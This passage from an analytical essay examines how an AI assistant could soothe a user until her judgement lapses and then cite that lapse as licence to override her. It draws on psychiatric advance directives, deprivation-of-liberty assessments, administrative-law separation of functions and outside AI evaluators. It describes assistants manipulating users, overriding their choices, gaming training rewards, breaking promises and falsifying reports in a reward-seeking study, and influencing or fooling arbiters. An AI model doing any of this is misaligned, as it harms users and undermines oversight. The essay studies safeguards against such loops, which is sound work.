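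Deciding when Alice can revoke the directive is harder. If she can cancel it the moment she wants a burger, it doesn't bind her, but if she can never cancel it, the assistant may hold her to a view she has good reasons to reject. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that a patient will most likely still be legally competent when clinicians enforce such a contract, so they may be overruling a sound decision.

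In the Netherlands, someone has to meet the same conditions to revoke a directive as to make one, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (Gloeckler, Scholten and Biller-Andorno, 2025). In Germany, where people can use directives to refuse psychiatric treatment, revocation has no formal requirements. Gloeckler and colleagues think this makes sense, because refusing treatment can be very risky while changing one's mind and accepting it is comparatively safe. The same reasoning suggests that revocation should be easier when a mistake would do little harm.

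A burger is a small risk, so a short delay would probably be enough. Alice could end her directive by asking on two different days. A craving on Friday evening will often have passed by Sunday, but a real change of mind should last. The assistant shouldn't discuss food with her in between, or the delay would give it two more days to influence her. It also shouldn't judge whether she is fit to revoke the directive, since that would restore the licence to override her that the directive was meant to control.

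Waiting until Sunday won't show whether a change of mind was considered or came from six weeks of soothing, since either kind would last that long. Only a limit on the soothing itself, such as the sentence Alice could have added to her instruction, addresses this problem.

### When the instruction is vague

Alice asked the assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. It is unclear whether that includes a slice of her own birthday cake or a burger after a ten-mile run. If the assistant decides, it can interpret the instruction broadly to stop her, or narrowly when it would earn a commission from a sale.

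Patients have this problem too. One person whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed had a directive that allowed for a bit of excitement, and found it hard to judge where normal excitement ended and a manic episode began. More detail helps, but Scholten and colleagues found that some clinicians, especially in Germany, feared that detailed instructions would leave them unable to respond to unforeseen situations.

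When the stakes are low, a narrow instruction is better. Alice might write, "Until 31 March, don't order burgers or fried food for me from Monday to Friday. I can cancel this by asking on two different days. Don't try to change my mind about it." If a request falls outside those words or is ambiguous, the assistant should follow what she wants now. She will sometimes eat badly as a result, but the assistant can't extend its authority by reinterpreting her words.

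### When the system decides that the directive applies

Suppose Alice had written, "Overrule me whenever my judgement about food lapses." If the assistant decides what counts as a lapse, the loop returns, because the assistant can change what she wants, call the change a lapse, and cite her own instruction as permission to overrule her.

The Dutch act requires a judge to decide, but the delay frustrates people. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose authorisation didn't arrive within the three days, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment had to start immediately. The government has considered giving clinicians more power while they wait for the judge. Under Internetconsultatie's *Voorstel van wet*, a draft bill that ministers sent to the president of the Dutch supreme court for advice in May 2025, the responsible clinician could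 start compulsory care once the prosecutor had applied to the judge. The clinician wouldn't be acting alone, because a psychiatrist would already have assessed the patient. Van Melle and colleagues prefer a faster court procedure, in which the treating psychiatrist and someone the patient trusts apply together and a judge rules within 24 hours.

A decision about takeaways doesn't need a judge, but Alice can choose a trigger that other people can check. "More than three takeaways in a week" is a better trigger than "poor judgement", because her sister can count the orders. People may still disagree about triggers that need interpretation. One patient's sister rang the clinicians to warn that the patient was becoming ill, and they answered, "We saw her yesterday and there was nothing wrong." Within a few weeks, it was clear that the sister had been right.

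If others can check the trigger, the assistant can't invent a lapse, but it can still cause one. Six weeks of reassurance could easily lead to four takeaways in a week. So anyone enforcing the directive should first see what the assistant has been telling Alice about food. If it had been reassuring her, her sister could still hold her to what she wrote in January, because the sister didn't cause the lapse and doesn't benefit from it. The assistant shouldn't be able to invoke the directive on its own.

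## Can an independent arbiter break the loop?

Alice's sister can count takeaways, but deciding whether a person's judgement has lapsed requires weighing evidence. The system that influenced Alice is a bad choice for that job. Lawyers have an old rule that no one should judge their own cause. The College of Physicians in London had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising without its licence, and half of such fines went to the College. In *Dr Bonham's Case* (1610), the judge, Edward Coke, objected that the College's officers couldn't be judges and parties at once.

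The rule doesn't require proof that anyone was unfair. In *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords set aside a decision by the Lord Chancellor because he owned shares in the canal company that had won. Nobody supposed that the shares had swayed him, but the Lords wanted courts to avoid even the appearance of bias. An operator that earns a commission on Alice's replacement meal has the same kind of interest. It also has its own conduct to defend, since its assistant may have caused the change in what she wants.

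### Outside assessors in hospitals and care homes

England and Wales apply the rule to people whom hospitals and care homes want to confine. Under the Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards, which Parliament added to the Mental Capacity Act, a home can't decide on its own that confinement is best for a resident who lacks the capacity to agree to it. Kingston Council's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards* explains that the home must apply to the local authority that commissions the service. The authority acts as the supervisory body and arranges assessments.

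At least two people carry these out. One is a doctor with experience of mental disorder. The other, the best interests assessor, is a social worker, nurse, psychologist or occupational therapist, according to Dartford and Gravesham NHS Trust's *What are Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards (DoLS)*. Both should look for a less restrictive way of providing the care. Neither may have a financial interest in the case, and the best interests assessor can't be involved in the resident's care.

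Medical Protection's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists six assessments, which must be completed within 21 days for a standard authorisation. They cover the resident's age, capacity and mental health, whether this scheme or the Mental Health Act should apply, and whether confinement is in her best interests. The assessors also check for binding refusals, such as an objection from someone with legal authority to decide for her. If any of the six requirements isn't met, the supervisory body can't authorise the home to confine her.

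SCIE, an organisation that advises on social care, says that when a home applies again for the same person, the doctor should consider how she responded last time. If she is still unhappy, the best interests assessor has to take that into account when judging whether the restrictions are proportionate. So a resident's anger is a reason to doubt the restrictions, whereas Alice's assistant can treat Alice's anger as a reason to override her.

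She can ask the supervisory body for a review or challenge the authorisation in the Court of Protection, with free legal aid whatever her means. A representative, often a relative or friend, keeps in touch with her and can bring the challenge on her behalf. But representatives aren't fully independent of the supervisory body whose decisions they might challenge. According to Cardiff and the Vale Mental Capacity Act Partnership's *Deprivation of Liberty Safeguards*, that body looks into representatives who seem to have lost touch with the person or stopped acting in her interests.

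The scheme has been slow. According to NHS England, supervisory bodies completed only 19% of standard applications within 21 days in the year to March 2023. Applications took 156 days on average to complete, and about 126,000 were outstanding at the end of the year. A home can itself authorise an urgent confinement for seven days. If no assessor has come by the time that runs out, the resident usually stays where she is, so delay favours the home.

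Some assessments have also been formalities. In *London Borough of Hillingdon v Neary* (2011), a council had kept Steven Neary, a young autistic man, in a unit it ran for most of 2010, although his father wanted him home. The council was also the supervisory body, and it repeatedly authorised the confinement. The Court of Protection found that the assessments had barely considered whether he could live at home, that the council had hardly examined them, and that the confinement was unlawful. He had returned to his father by then only because a judge ordered it after almost a year.

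On 2 June 2026, the UK Supreme Court narrowed the scheme. Under its 2014 ruling, people were deprived of their liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and weren't free to leave, and those without capacity couldn't consent to this. About 400,000 people in England and Wales were in that position, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Three members of chambers appear in a landmark Supreme Court decision* (2026). The court has now decided that someone who lacks capacity can still give valid consent. According to the government's guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the person must be aware of their surroundings, have a basic level of understanding, and be able to express that they accept the situation or are happy with it. If they consent, the home doesn't need an outside assessor's approval.

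Three charities that intervened in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*. But the ruling gives weight to what residents express even when they lack legal capacity, and it could let assessors with a long backlog concentrate on people who object.

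However, a resident may seem content because of what the home has done to her. Under the guidance, her compliance doesn't automatically count as consent, and serious doubt rules out valid consent. Assessors should consider what she said or did in the past, and whether sedation, fear, pressure or not wanting to be a burden is affecting what she expresses now. But the home's own staff often decide whether there is enough doubt to refer her. Under a similar rule, the Alice who ends up happy with her soothing assistant might never meet an arbiter, so at least some reviews should happen even if no one complains.

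### What an arbiter would need

To judge whether an operator may override Alice, an arbiter would need:

- independence from the operator, including in who pays and who can dismiss it
- evidence that the operator didn't select
- authority to ask how her preference arose
- a default for when the answer is unclear

The care scheme only partly meets these conditions. The same authority commissions both the assessments and the care, and much of the evidence comes from the home's own notes. The capacity test establishes whether a resident can decide, but not who left her unable to. Alice's arbiter would have to investigate both, using whatever evidence of the cause is available from holdouts and logs.

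The default matters most when arbiters are slow. If Alice's choice stands until somebody rules against it, a 156-day delay means she can eat burgers for 156 days, roughly as she asked. If the override stands in the meantime, the operator gets what it wants by waiting. An emergency like the cancelled insulin deliveries needs a different default, but the hold should be short. If the arbiter concludes that Alice's judgement is impaired but can't tell who impaired it, the operator shouldn't be the one to override her, though her doctor might still have grounds to step in.

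Even specialists struggle to get evidence. AI companies have begun admitting outside evaluators, who assess the risks of models but don't settle disputes with users. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but can require redactions in set categories and decides what falls within them. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a House of Commons committee asked about this, White (2026) replied for Anthropic in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*,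 declining to supply the missing material and accepting that its absence makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

OpenAI's terms of November 2026 are narrower. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four evaluators, explains in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI approves the evaluator's staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that another evaluator, Apollo Research, can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently.

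Who funds the arbiter is also a problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. By contrast, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot.

An arbiter bound by such terms could tell Alice that the operator was wrong but might not be free to show her why. Her own conversations should be easier to obtain than a company's research secrets, because she can agree to share them. But she can't release the results of a holdout, because they are about other people and belong to the operator.

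### Human and AI arbiters

Human arbiters need time to review each case. OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.2 million users a week show heightened attachment. Spending half an hour on each would take 600,000 hours, a year's full-time work for more than 300 people. A large company could afford that, but half an hour isn't long enough to read several months of conversations.

People also disagree. When the clinicians who worked with OpenAI rated whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, they reached the same conclusion 71% to 77% of the time, which the company calls fair reliability. Some simple arithmetic shows what this could mean. Suppose that each reply has a right rating, that all clinicians are equally accurate, and that they make mistakes independently. If each is right with probability a, two of them agree with probability

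a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 71% to 77% then implies that each clinician is right about 82% to 87% of the time, and that a majority of three would be right about 92% to 95%. But these clinicians were rating a chatbot's replies, and deciding whether six weeks of messages changed what someone wants is probably harder. People who trained in the same profession may also make the same mistakes.

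An AI arbiter could read all of Alice's conversations in seconds and rule within minutes. Another copy of the assistant's model would be a poor choice. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared nine models' ratings of more than 5,000 answers with human experts' ratings. Some models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, systematically scored their own answers too high, and they also favoured answers from other models in the same family.

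Not all such favouritism is a mistake, since a strong model may prefer its own answer because it is better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates justified from unjustified favouritism by using problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and coding. Stronger models were better judges overall, and much of their preference for their own work was justified. But when their own answers were wrong, stronger models were more inclined than weaker ones to favour them anyway. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this problem. Whether it was reasonable to tell Alice that one meal makes no difference has no checkable answer, so the two kinds of favouritism would be hard to tell apart in her case.

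Using a different company's model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, and also that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

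Shared errors remove much of the benefit of a panel. If three judges are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right about 94% of the time, but only 85% of the time if they always err together. Today's models are much stronger than the ones in these studies, but that won't make a panel's members more independent if errors become more alike as models improve.

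Although these experiments measured how models score answers, not how well they detect manipulation, they give an operator good reason to test an AI arbiter on conversations in which researchers know what the assistant did to the user. An AI system could search the logs for passages that might matter and leave the decision to a person. Someone should also check a random sample of what the AI system left out, since it might overlook the same things as the assistant.

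### Can the system influence the arbiter?

If the arbiter interviews Alice, she will sincerely say that one meal makes no difference and that worrying is bad for her too. She may not remember where she learned to say this, so an arbiter relying on the interview alone could mistake the assistant's arguments for her own reflections. To address a similar difficulty, assessors following the government's guidance on deprivation of liberty must review the person's notes and speak to their family and staff, over several visits if necessary. Alice's sister, for example, might remember how Alice talked about food in January.

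Reading the assistant's summary of Alice would be worse. A note such as "relaxed about diet, becomes hostile when questioned" may be accurate, but it leaves out six weeks of reassurance and makes her complaint look like a symptom. The arbiter should read the original messages, including what the assistant said before each of Alice's replies. It should be able to get them from a system the assistant can't edit.

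Questioning the assistant directly is also risky. A human arbiter may be no better at spotting its false claims than participants were in the persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. An AI arbiter might resist some of the arguments that work on people, but the assistant could learn which wording the arbiter approves of. The experiment by Hahm and colleagues showed that a judge's choices can reinforce even wording the judge doesn't prefer.

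If the arbiter needs an explanation, it can send the assistant written questions and check the answers against the logs. The operator shouldn't train the assistant on the arbiter's approval of those answers, because that would reward the assistant for sounding innocent.

### How often would the arbiter have to catch it?

An arbiter can prevent loops as well as stop them, because the risk of detection lowers the expected gain from starting one. In the worked example, suppose the assistant gets a private benefit of 1 whenever its swap goes ahead. Its expected payoff per decision is 1.08 if it leaves Alice's reliability at 0.9 and asks her, and 1.20 if it lowers her reliability to 0.55 and obtains the licence.

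Now suppose that an arbiter catches it with probability d and withdraws the licence. The assistant then has to ask a woman who judges its swaps correctly only 55% of the time. Asking her is worth 0.15 to her, and she approves 51% of the swaps, so the assistant expects 0.66. Starting the loop is therefore worth

(1 − d) × 1.20 + d × 0.66 = 1.20 − 0.54d

This falls below 1.08 when d is above about 0.22. An arbiter that missed three loops out of four would still remove the gain.

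The result depends heavily on how much the assistant values getting its way:

| Private benefit b | Detection rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 22% |
| 2 | 52% |
| 5 | 72% |
| So large that Alice's good hardly matters | 86% |

A penalty would lower the detection rates needed. If a caught assistant also lost its private benefit, it would expect only 0.15, and a detection rate of about 11% would be enough when b is 1. This is another reason for operators to give up commissions on preferences their assistants have changed.

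The calculation assumes that the arbiter rules before the first override. If the arbiter instead has a 40% chance of catching the loop, but only halfway through a hundred dinners, the assistant's expected payoff is about 1.09 per dinner, slightly more than it would get by leaving Alice alone. The calculation also treats d as fixed, although an assistant could lower it by working more slowly or by using reassurances that are each defensible. If the assistant has also made Alice agree to everything, it loses nothing by being caught, because it gets the same 1.20 from asking her as from overriding her. If the loop is incidental, the assistant has no plan to deter, so the arbiter's findings would have to change how the operator trains it.

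The detection rate also depends on how much proof the arbiter requires. In the hypothetical trial, the chance that the soothing had changed Alice could be as low as 40%. An arbiter who required a chance above 50% might never act in such cases, however many users the assistant had changed. Putting the burden of proof on the operator would catch far more loops, but a false accusation can hurt the user too. If a concussion, rather than the soothing, had made Alice unreliable, the assistant would have to keep asking her even though overriding her would serve her better.

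Catching the assistant doesn't restore Alice's judgement either. Until she recovers, asking her leaves her slightly worse off than overriding her did, so the arbiter also needs the power to order repairs and to check later whether they worked.

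## Does separating persuasion from adjudication help?

An outside arbiter takes time and money, so a company may prefer to divide the work internally. One part of its system would talk to Alice about food, and another would decide whether her order stands. Lawyers call this a separation of functions. It has a long history in government agencies, many of which investigate people, accuse them of breaking rules and then judge the accusation.

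### The argument in administrative law

US immigration officials arrested Wong Yang Sung, a Chinese sailor, for overstaying his shore leave. An inspector held a hearing and recommended deporting him. Inspectors normally didn't hear cases they had investigated themselves, but they all did both jobs, so two inspectors could each judge cases the other had investigated. The inspector running a hearing often had to present the government's evidence too. In *Wong Yang Sung v. McGrath* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the hearing violated the Administrative Procedure Act.

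The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 governs how federal agencies make decisions. Staff who investigate or prosecute a case may not help decide that case or a related one, except by giving evidence or arguing openly at the hearing. They also may not supervise the officer who hears the case.

The Court quoted several official studies to explain why. A 1940 committee thought that nobody could judge a case with detachment while trying to make it as strong as possible. It added that assigning the two jobs in a case to different inspectors wasn't enough, because inspectors who all do the same mixture of work drift towards "an identity of viewpoint". The government objected to the cost of separation, but the Court replied that Congress had already decided fairness was worth the expense. Later that year, Congress exempted deportation hearings from the Act.

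The Act also exempts the heads of agencies, who may approve an accusation and later rule on it. The U.S. Supreme Court explained why the Constitution allows this in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975). A Wisconsin medical board had investigated a doctor, Duane Larkin, and planned to hold its own hearing on whether to suspend his licence. A lower court stopped the hearing, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It presumed that officials are honest and said that anyone objecting must show that the risk of bias is too high in practice. It pointed out that judges who sign arrest warrants may later preside over the trials. Finding enough evidence to accuse someone is also different from finding them guilty, so a board can clear a doctor after a full hearing without admitting that it was wrong to accuse him.

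Redish and McCall (2018), in *Due Process Free Expression and the Administrative State*, call this decision "embarrassingly poorly reasoned" and criticise its attempt to distinguish agencies from courts. Asimow (2023), in *Greenlighting Administrative Prosecution*, sees a practical benefit in combining the roles, because agency heads can correct staff whose priorities have drifted from their own. The worry is that confirmation bias may make it hard for the heads to reject a case they approved. Asimow also notes that the vast majority of accused people settle, so the accusation is the only decision that matters for them. Few people would contest a cancelled dinner either, so an assistant that flags Alice's order may in effect decide her case even if another model makes the ruling.

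The evidence that separation changes decisions is weak. Philip Elman, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, argued that agencies are reluctant to dismiss cases they brought themselves. Posner, in *The Behavior of Administrative Agencies*, tested this on the National Labor Relations Board, which approved every complaint itself until 1942 and lost that power entirely to an independent official in 1947. In cases about discrimination against union members, the Board dismissed 18% completely in the sampled years up to 1947 and 19% in the later ones. The samples contained only 114 and 59 cases, so Posner could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The dismissal rate across all the Board's unfair-practice cases rose from 13% to 23% after 1947, but Posner thought a growing caseload might explain that.

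More recent figures look worse for agencies. Between October 2010 and March 2015, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, won 90% of contested cases before its own judges and 69% in federal court, according to Wall Street Journal figures reported by Compliance Week. One former SEC judge said the chief judge had questioned her loyalty to the agency. The SEC's inspector general later found no evidence of bias, Carton (2016) reports. The SEC may have won more often before its own judges because it sent them its stronger cases.

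These disputes are all about whether a judge will assess the facts fairly. In a self-licensing loop, the assistant may also have influenced the facts themselves. Nothing the board said to Larkin in 1973 could change whether he had let an unlicensed doctor work at his clinic in 1972. But what the assistant told Alice in February may strongly affect whether her judgement is poor in March, and even a perfectly fair adjudicator could then find that it is poor.

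### Four levels of separation

The simplest option is for the company to instruct one model to support Alice in one session and to assess her order in another. This prevents the most direct form of the loop, in which the assistant argues with Alice about a burger and then rules on the argument. But the same model is likely to judge its own reassurances reasonable, much as the immigration inspectors shared a viewpoint. Both sessions also use the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so rewarding the model for overrides in one session can change how it talks to her in the other.

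Using different models to persuade and adjudicate reduces how much the two roles share a viewpoint, though models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It also doesn't restrict what information the persuading model passes to the adjudicating one. Under *Separation of functions*, a US transport department rule in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, staff who argued a case shouldn't privately give the decision-makers advice or factual material. Likewise, the assistant should submit evidence about Alice only where she can read it and reply.

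The company can also train the two models on different signals, so that the persuading model gets no reward when the adjudicating model grants an override. Training then no longer teaches the persuading model to make overrides happen. The loop can still arise incidentally, as when the assistant soothes Alice because users like being soothed. For example, OpenAI's router was separate from GPT-4o, and there is no sign that training rewarded GPT-4o for triggering the router, but users could still grow attached to a model trained partly on their approval.

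Finally, the company can put the roles in different teams with different incentives. A manager whose bonus depends on sales of replacement meals might choose whichever version of the assistant leads to the most overrides, even if its training never rewarded overrides. Separate teams prevent this as long as the people who choose the assistant don't share in the proceeds. The teams still have the same chief executive, who may want both more sales and fewer complaints.

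Separate teams can also make the institutional loop harder to notice. The adjudicating team should be rewarded separately and decide independently, but it still needs the original conversations so that it knows what the persuading team did.

### Why the training signal matters most

The Administrative Procedure Act protects hearing officers' incentives as well as their independence. Under provisions the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in 1950, the Civil Service Commission set hearing officers' pay without regard to the agency's ratings of them, and the agency could remove them only for good cause. A prosecutor's incentives are less of a problem, because even one who badly wants to win usually can't change what the defendant did. An assistant can change what Alice wants, so its incentives need at least as much care as the adjudicator's.

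A company could reward overrides without meaning to. Suppose it wants its assistant to refer users with poor judgement to an adjudicator, and rewards the assistant whenever the adjudicator upholds a referral. The reward is meant to encourage accurate referrals, but the assistant can also earn it by making users' judgement worse until the adjudicator agrees that it is poor.

Suppose that soothing raises the share of users with impaired judgement from s₀ to s₁. The adjudicator grants an override for a fraction h of impaired users and a fraction f of everyone else, and each override earns the assistant a bonus k. Soothing then earns it, per user, an extra

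k (s₁ − s₀)(h − f)

The term h − f measures how well the adjudicator distinguishes impaired users from others. So if the adjudicator looks only at a user's present state, improving its accuracy gives the assistant a stronger incentive to impair users.

Suppose soothing raises the impaired share from 5% to 15% and lowers the assistant's other reward by 0.02 points per user because a few people find it irritating. The table shows how large the bonus must be for soothing to increase the assistant's total reward.

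| Adjudicator | Extra overrides per 100 users | Bonus needed for soothing to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Decides at random | 0 | No bonus is enough |
| Careless (h = 50%, f = 30%) | 2.0 | Above 1.00 |
| Accurate (h = 90%, f = 2%) | 8.8 | Above 0.23 |
| Accurate, and refuses overrides for half the users whom soothing impaired | 4.3 | Above 0.47 |
| Accurate, and refuses overrides for all of them | −0.2 | No bonus is enough |

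An adjudicator that checks what caused the impairment helps, but it has to be right nearly every time to remove the incentive completely. Setting the bonus to zero removes the incentive whatever the adjudicator does. But if users enjoy being soothed, the 0.02 penalty for soothing them becomes a gain, and the assistant will soothe them even without a bonus.

The calculation assumes that a model will pursue whatever its training rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one training run. That run included no safety training, and an automated grader scored the model's work.

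The researchers trained copies of the model on invented documents to change what it believed about its grader. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means, while company leaders wanted honesty. In the other's, the two preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete a coding task only by breaking that promise.

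A copy of a late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also widened in a second test, where the model could falsify reports. In tests of harmless coding habits, such as which quotation marks to use, later versions sided more with the grader against users and the company's leaders. Their choices between users and leaders changed much less.

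If a persuading model behaves this way, telling it to respect Alice's choices may do little once it has learned that overrides earn reward. The same applies to an adjudicating model that has learned to expect reward for rulings that help sales. But the experiment covered one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the model had no user to influence. The documents also described the grader's preferences, whereas an assistant would have to discover for itself that users' impairment leads to overrides. Højmark and colleagues give companies a reason to keep such rewards out of training, but they don't show that an assistant would harm users to obtain them.

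A company would have to leave every result of an override out of the assistant's reward, including the adjudicator's ruling, any commission on the replacement meal, and the user's rating of that meal. The company could teach the assistant to make good referrals by scoring it on recorded conversations between other users and other systems, because nothing the assistant says can change those users.

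### What separation costs

The adjudicator will know Alice less well than her assistant does. It might flag "I'll die if I don't get a burger", which the assistant may recognise as a joke. The 1940 committee faced the same problem with immigration cases. It recommended that the investigating inspector present the evidence, because he already knew the case, and that somebody else judge it. Alice's assistant could likewise explain the joke as a witness, without recommending a ruling.

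Separation also slows decisions down. A second model might rule within seconds, but a human team can't, and some decisions can't wait. The assistant can urge a person in danger to call an ambulance without having permission to override anyone. For the few cases where it has to act first, such as the man with diabetes who cancels his insulin, the company can allow a short hold and send the case to the adjudicator immediately. Wisconsin's law similarly let the medical board suspend a doctor's licence for up to three months at a time, but required the board to start a separate legal action to have it revoked.

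If the man appeals against a longer hold, someone other than the adjudicator who approved it should hear the appeal. Even in *Withrow*, the U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that letting officials review their own earlier decisions raises problems that combining investigation and judgement doesn't.

It can also be hard to tell which part of a system is persuading. Telling Alice that burgers are salty is useful advice, but it may also change her order. If the test were whether the assistant meant to persuade her, a company could call almost anything advice. A US housing department rule, in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, avoids this problem. It bars investigators, prosecutors and staff who performed "conciliatory" functions in a case from advising on the decision. Conciliators try to bring two sides to an agreement, so even fair ones have been trying to change people's minds.

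A company could adopt the same test and disqualify any model that has discussed food with Alice, however good its advice was. The adjudicator would also have to be careful, because its questions might influence her. It could ask what she wants and why, and leave any advice about salads to the assistant.

### Persuasion without the power to override

A simpler approach is never to let the assistant override Alice. It could warn her about her blood pressure, argue for the salad and tell her she is making a mistake, but if she still wanted the burger, the assistant would order it. Nobody would have to decide whether her wish was defective or who had caused the defect, and the assistant couldn't gain a licence to override her by making her less reliable.

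The drawback is that some people do need protection from their own decisions. In the worked example, the user with a concussion lost 0.3 per decision when the assistant had to ask her, and a user whom the assistant confused to obtain its licence lost the same amount. These numbers roughly suggest that, if both groups make equally many decisions, the power to override helps users overall only if more of them are impaired for unrelated reasons than are caught in loops.

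Nobody knows the real proportions, but the comparison probably makes the power to override look better than it is. A doctor or relative can often help the woman with concussion, so the assistant isn't her only protection. A woman in a self-licensing loop may not realise that she needs help, and the people around her may see only that the assistant is looking after her.

Removing the assistant's power to override Alice doesn't stop it from talking her into things, so she still needs the limits on persuasion. The whole company also has to give up that power. If the assistant can't cancel an order but the company's payment service can, the loop can still run through the payment service, and the company has to rely again on separating roles and rewards.

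The case for giving the company no power to override Alice is strong when she is choosing dinner, because a mistake does little harm and she chooses again tomorrow. It is weaker when a user is about to send her life savings to a stranger. In that case, the company might keep the power to delay the payment for a day while someone outside the company checks it, provided that neither the assistant nor the team that runs it gains from the delay.
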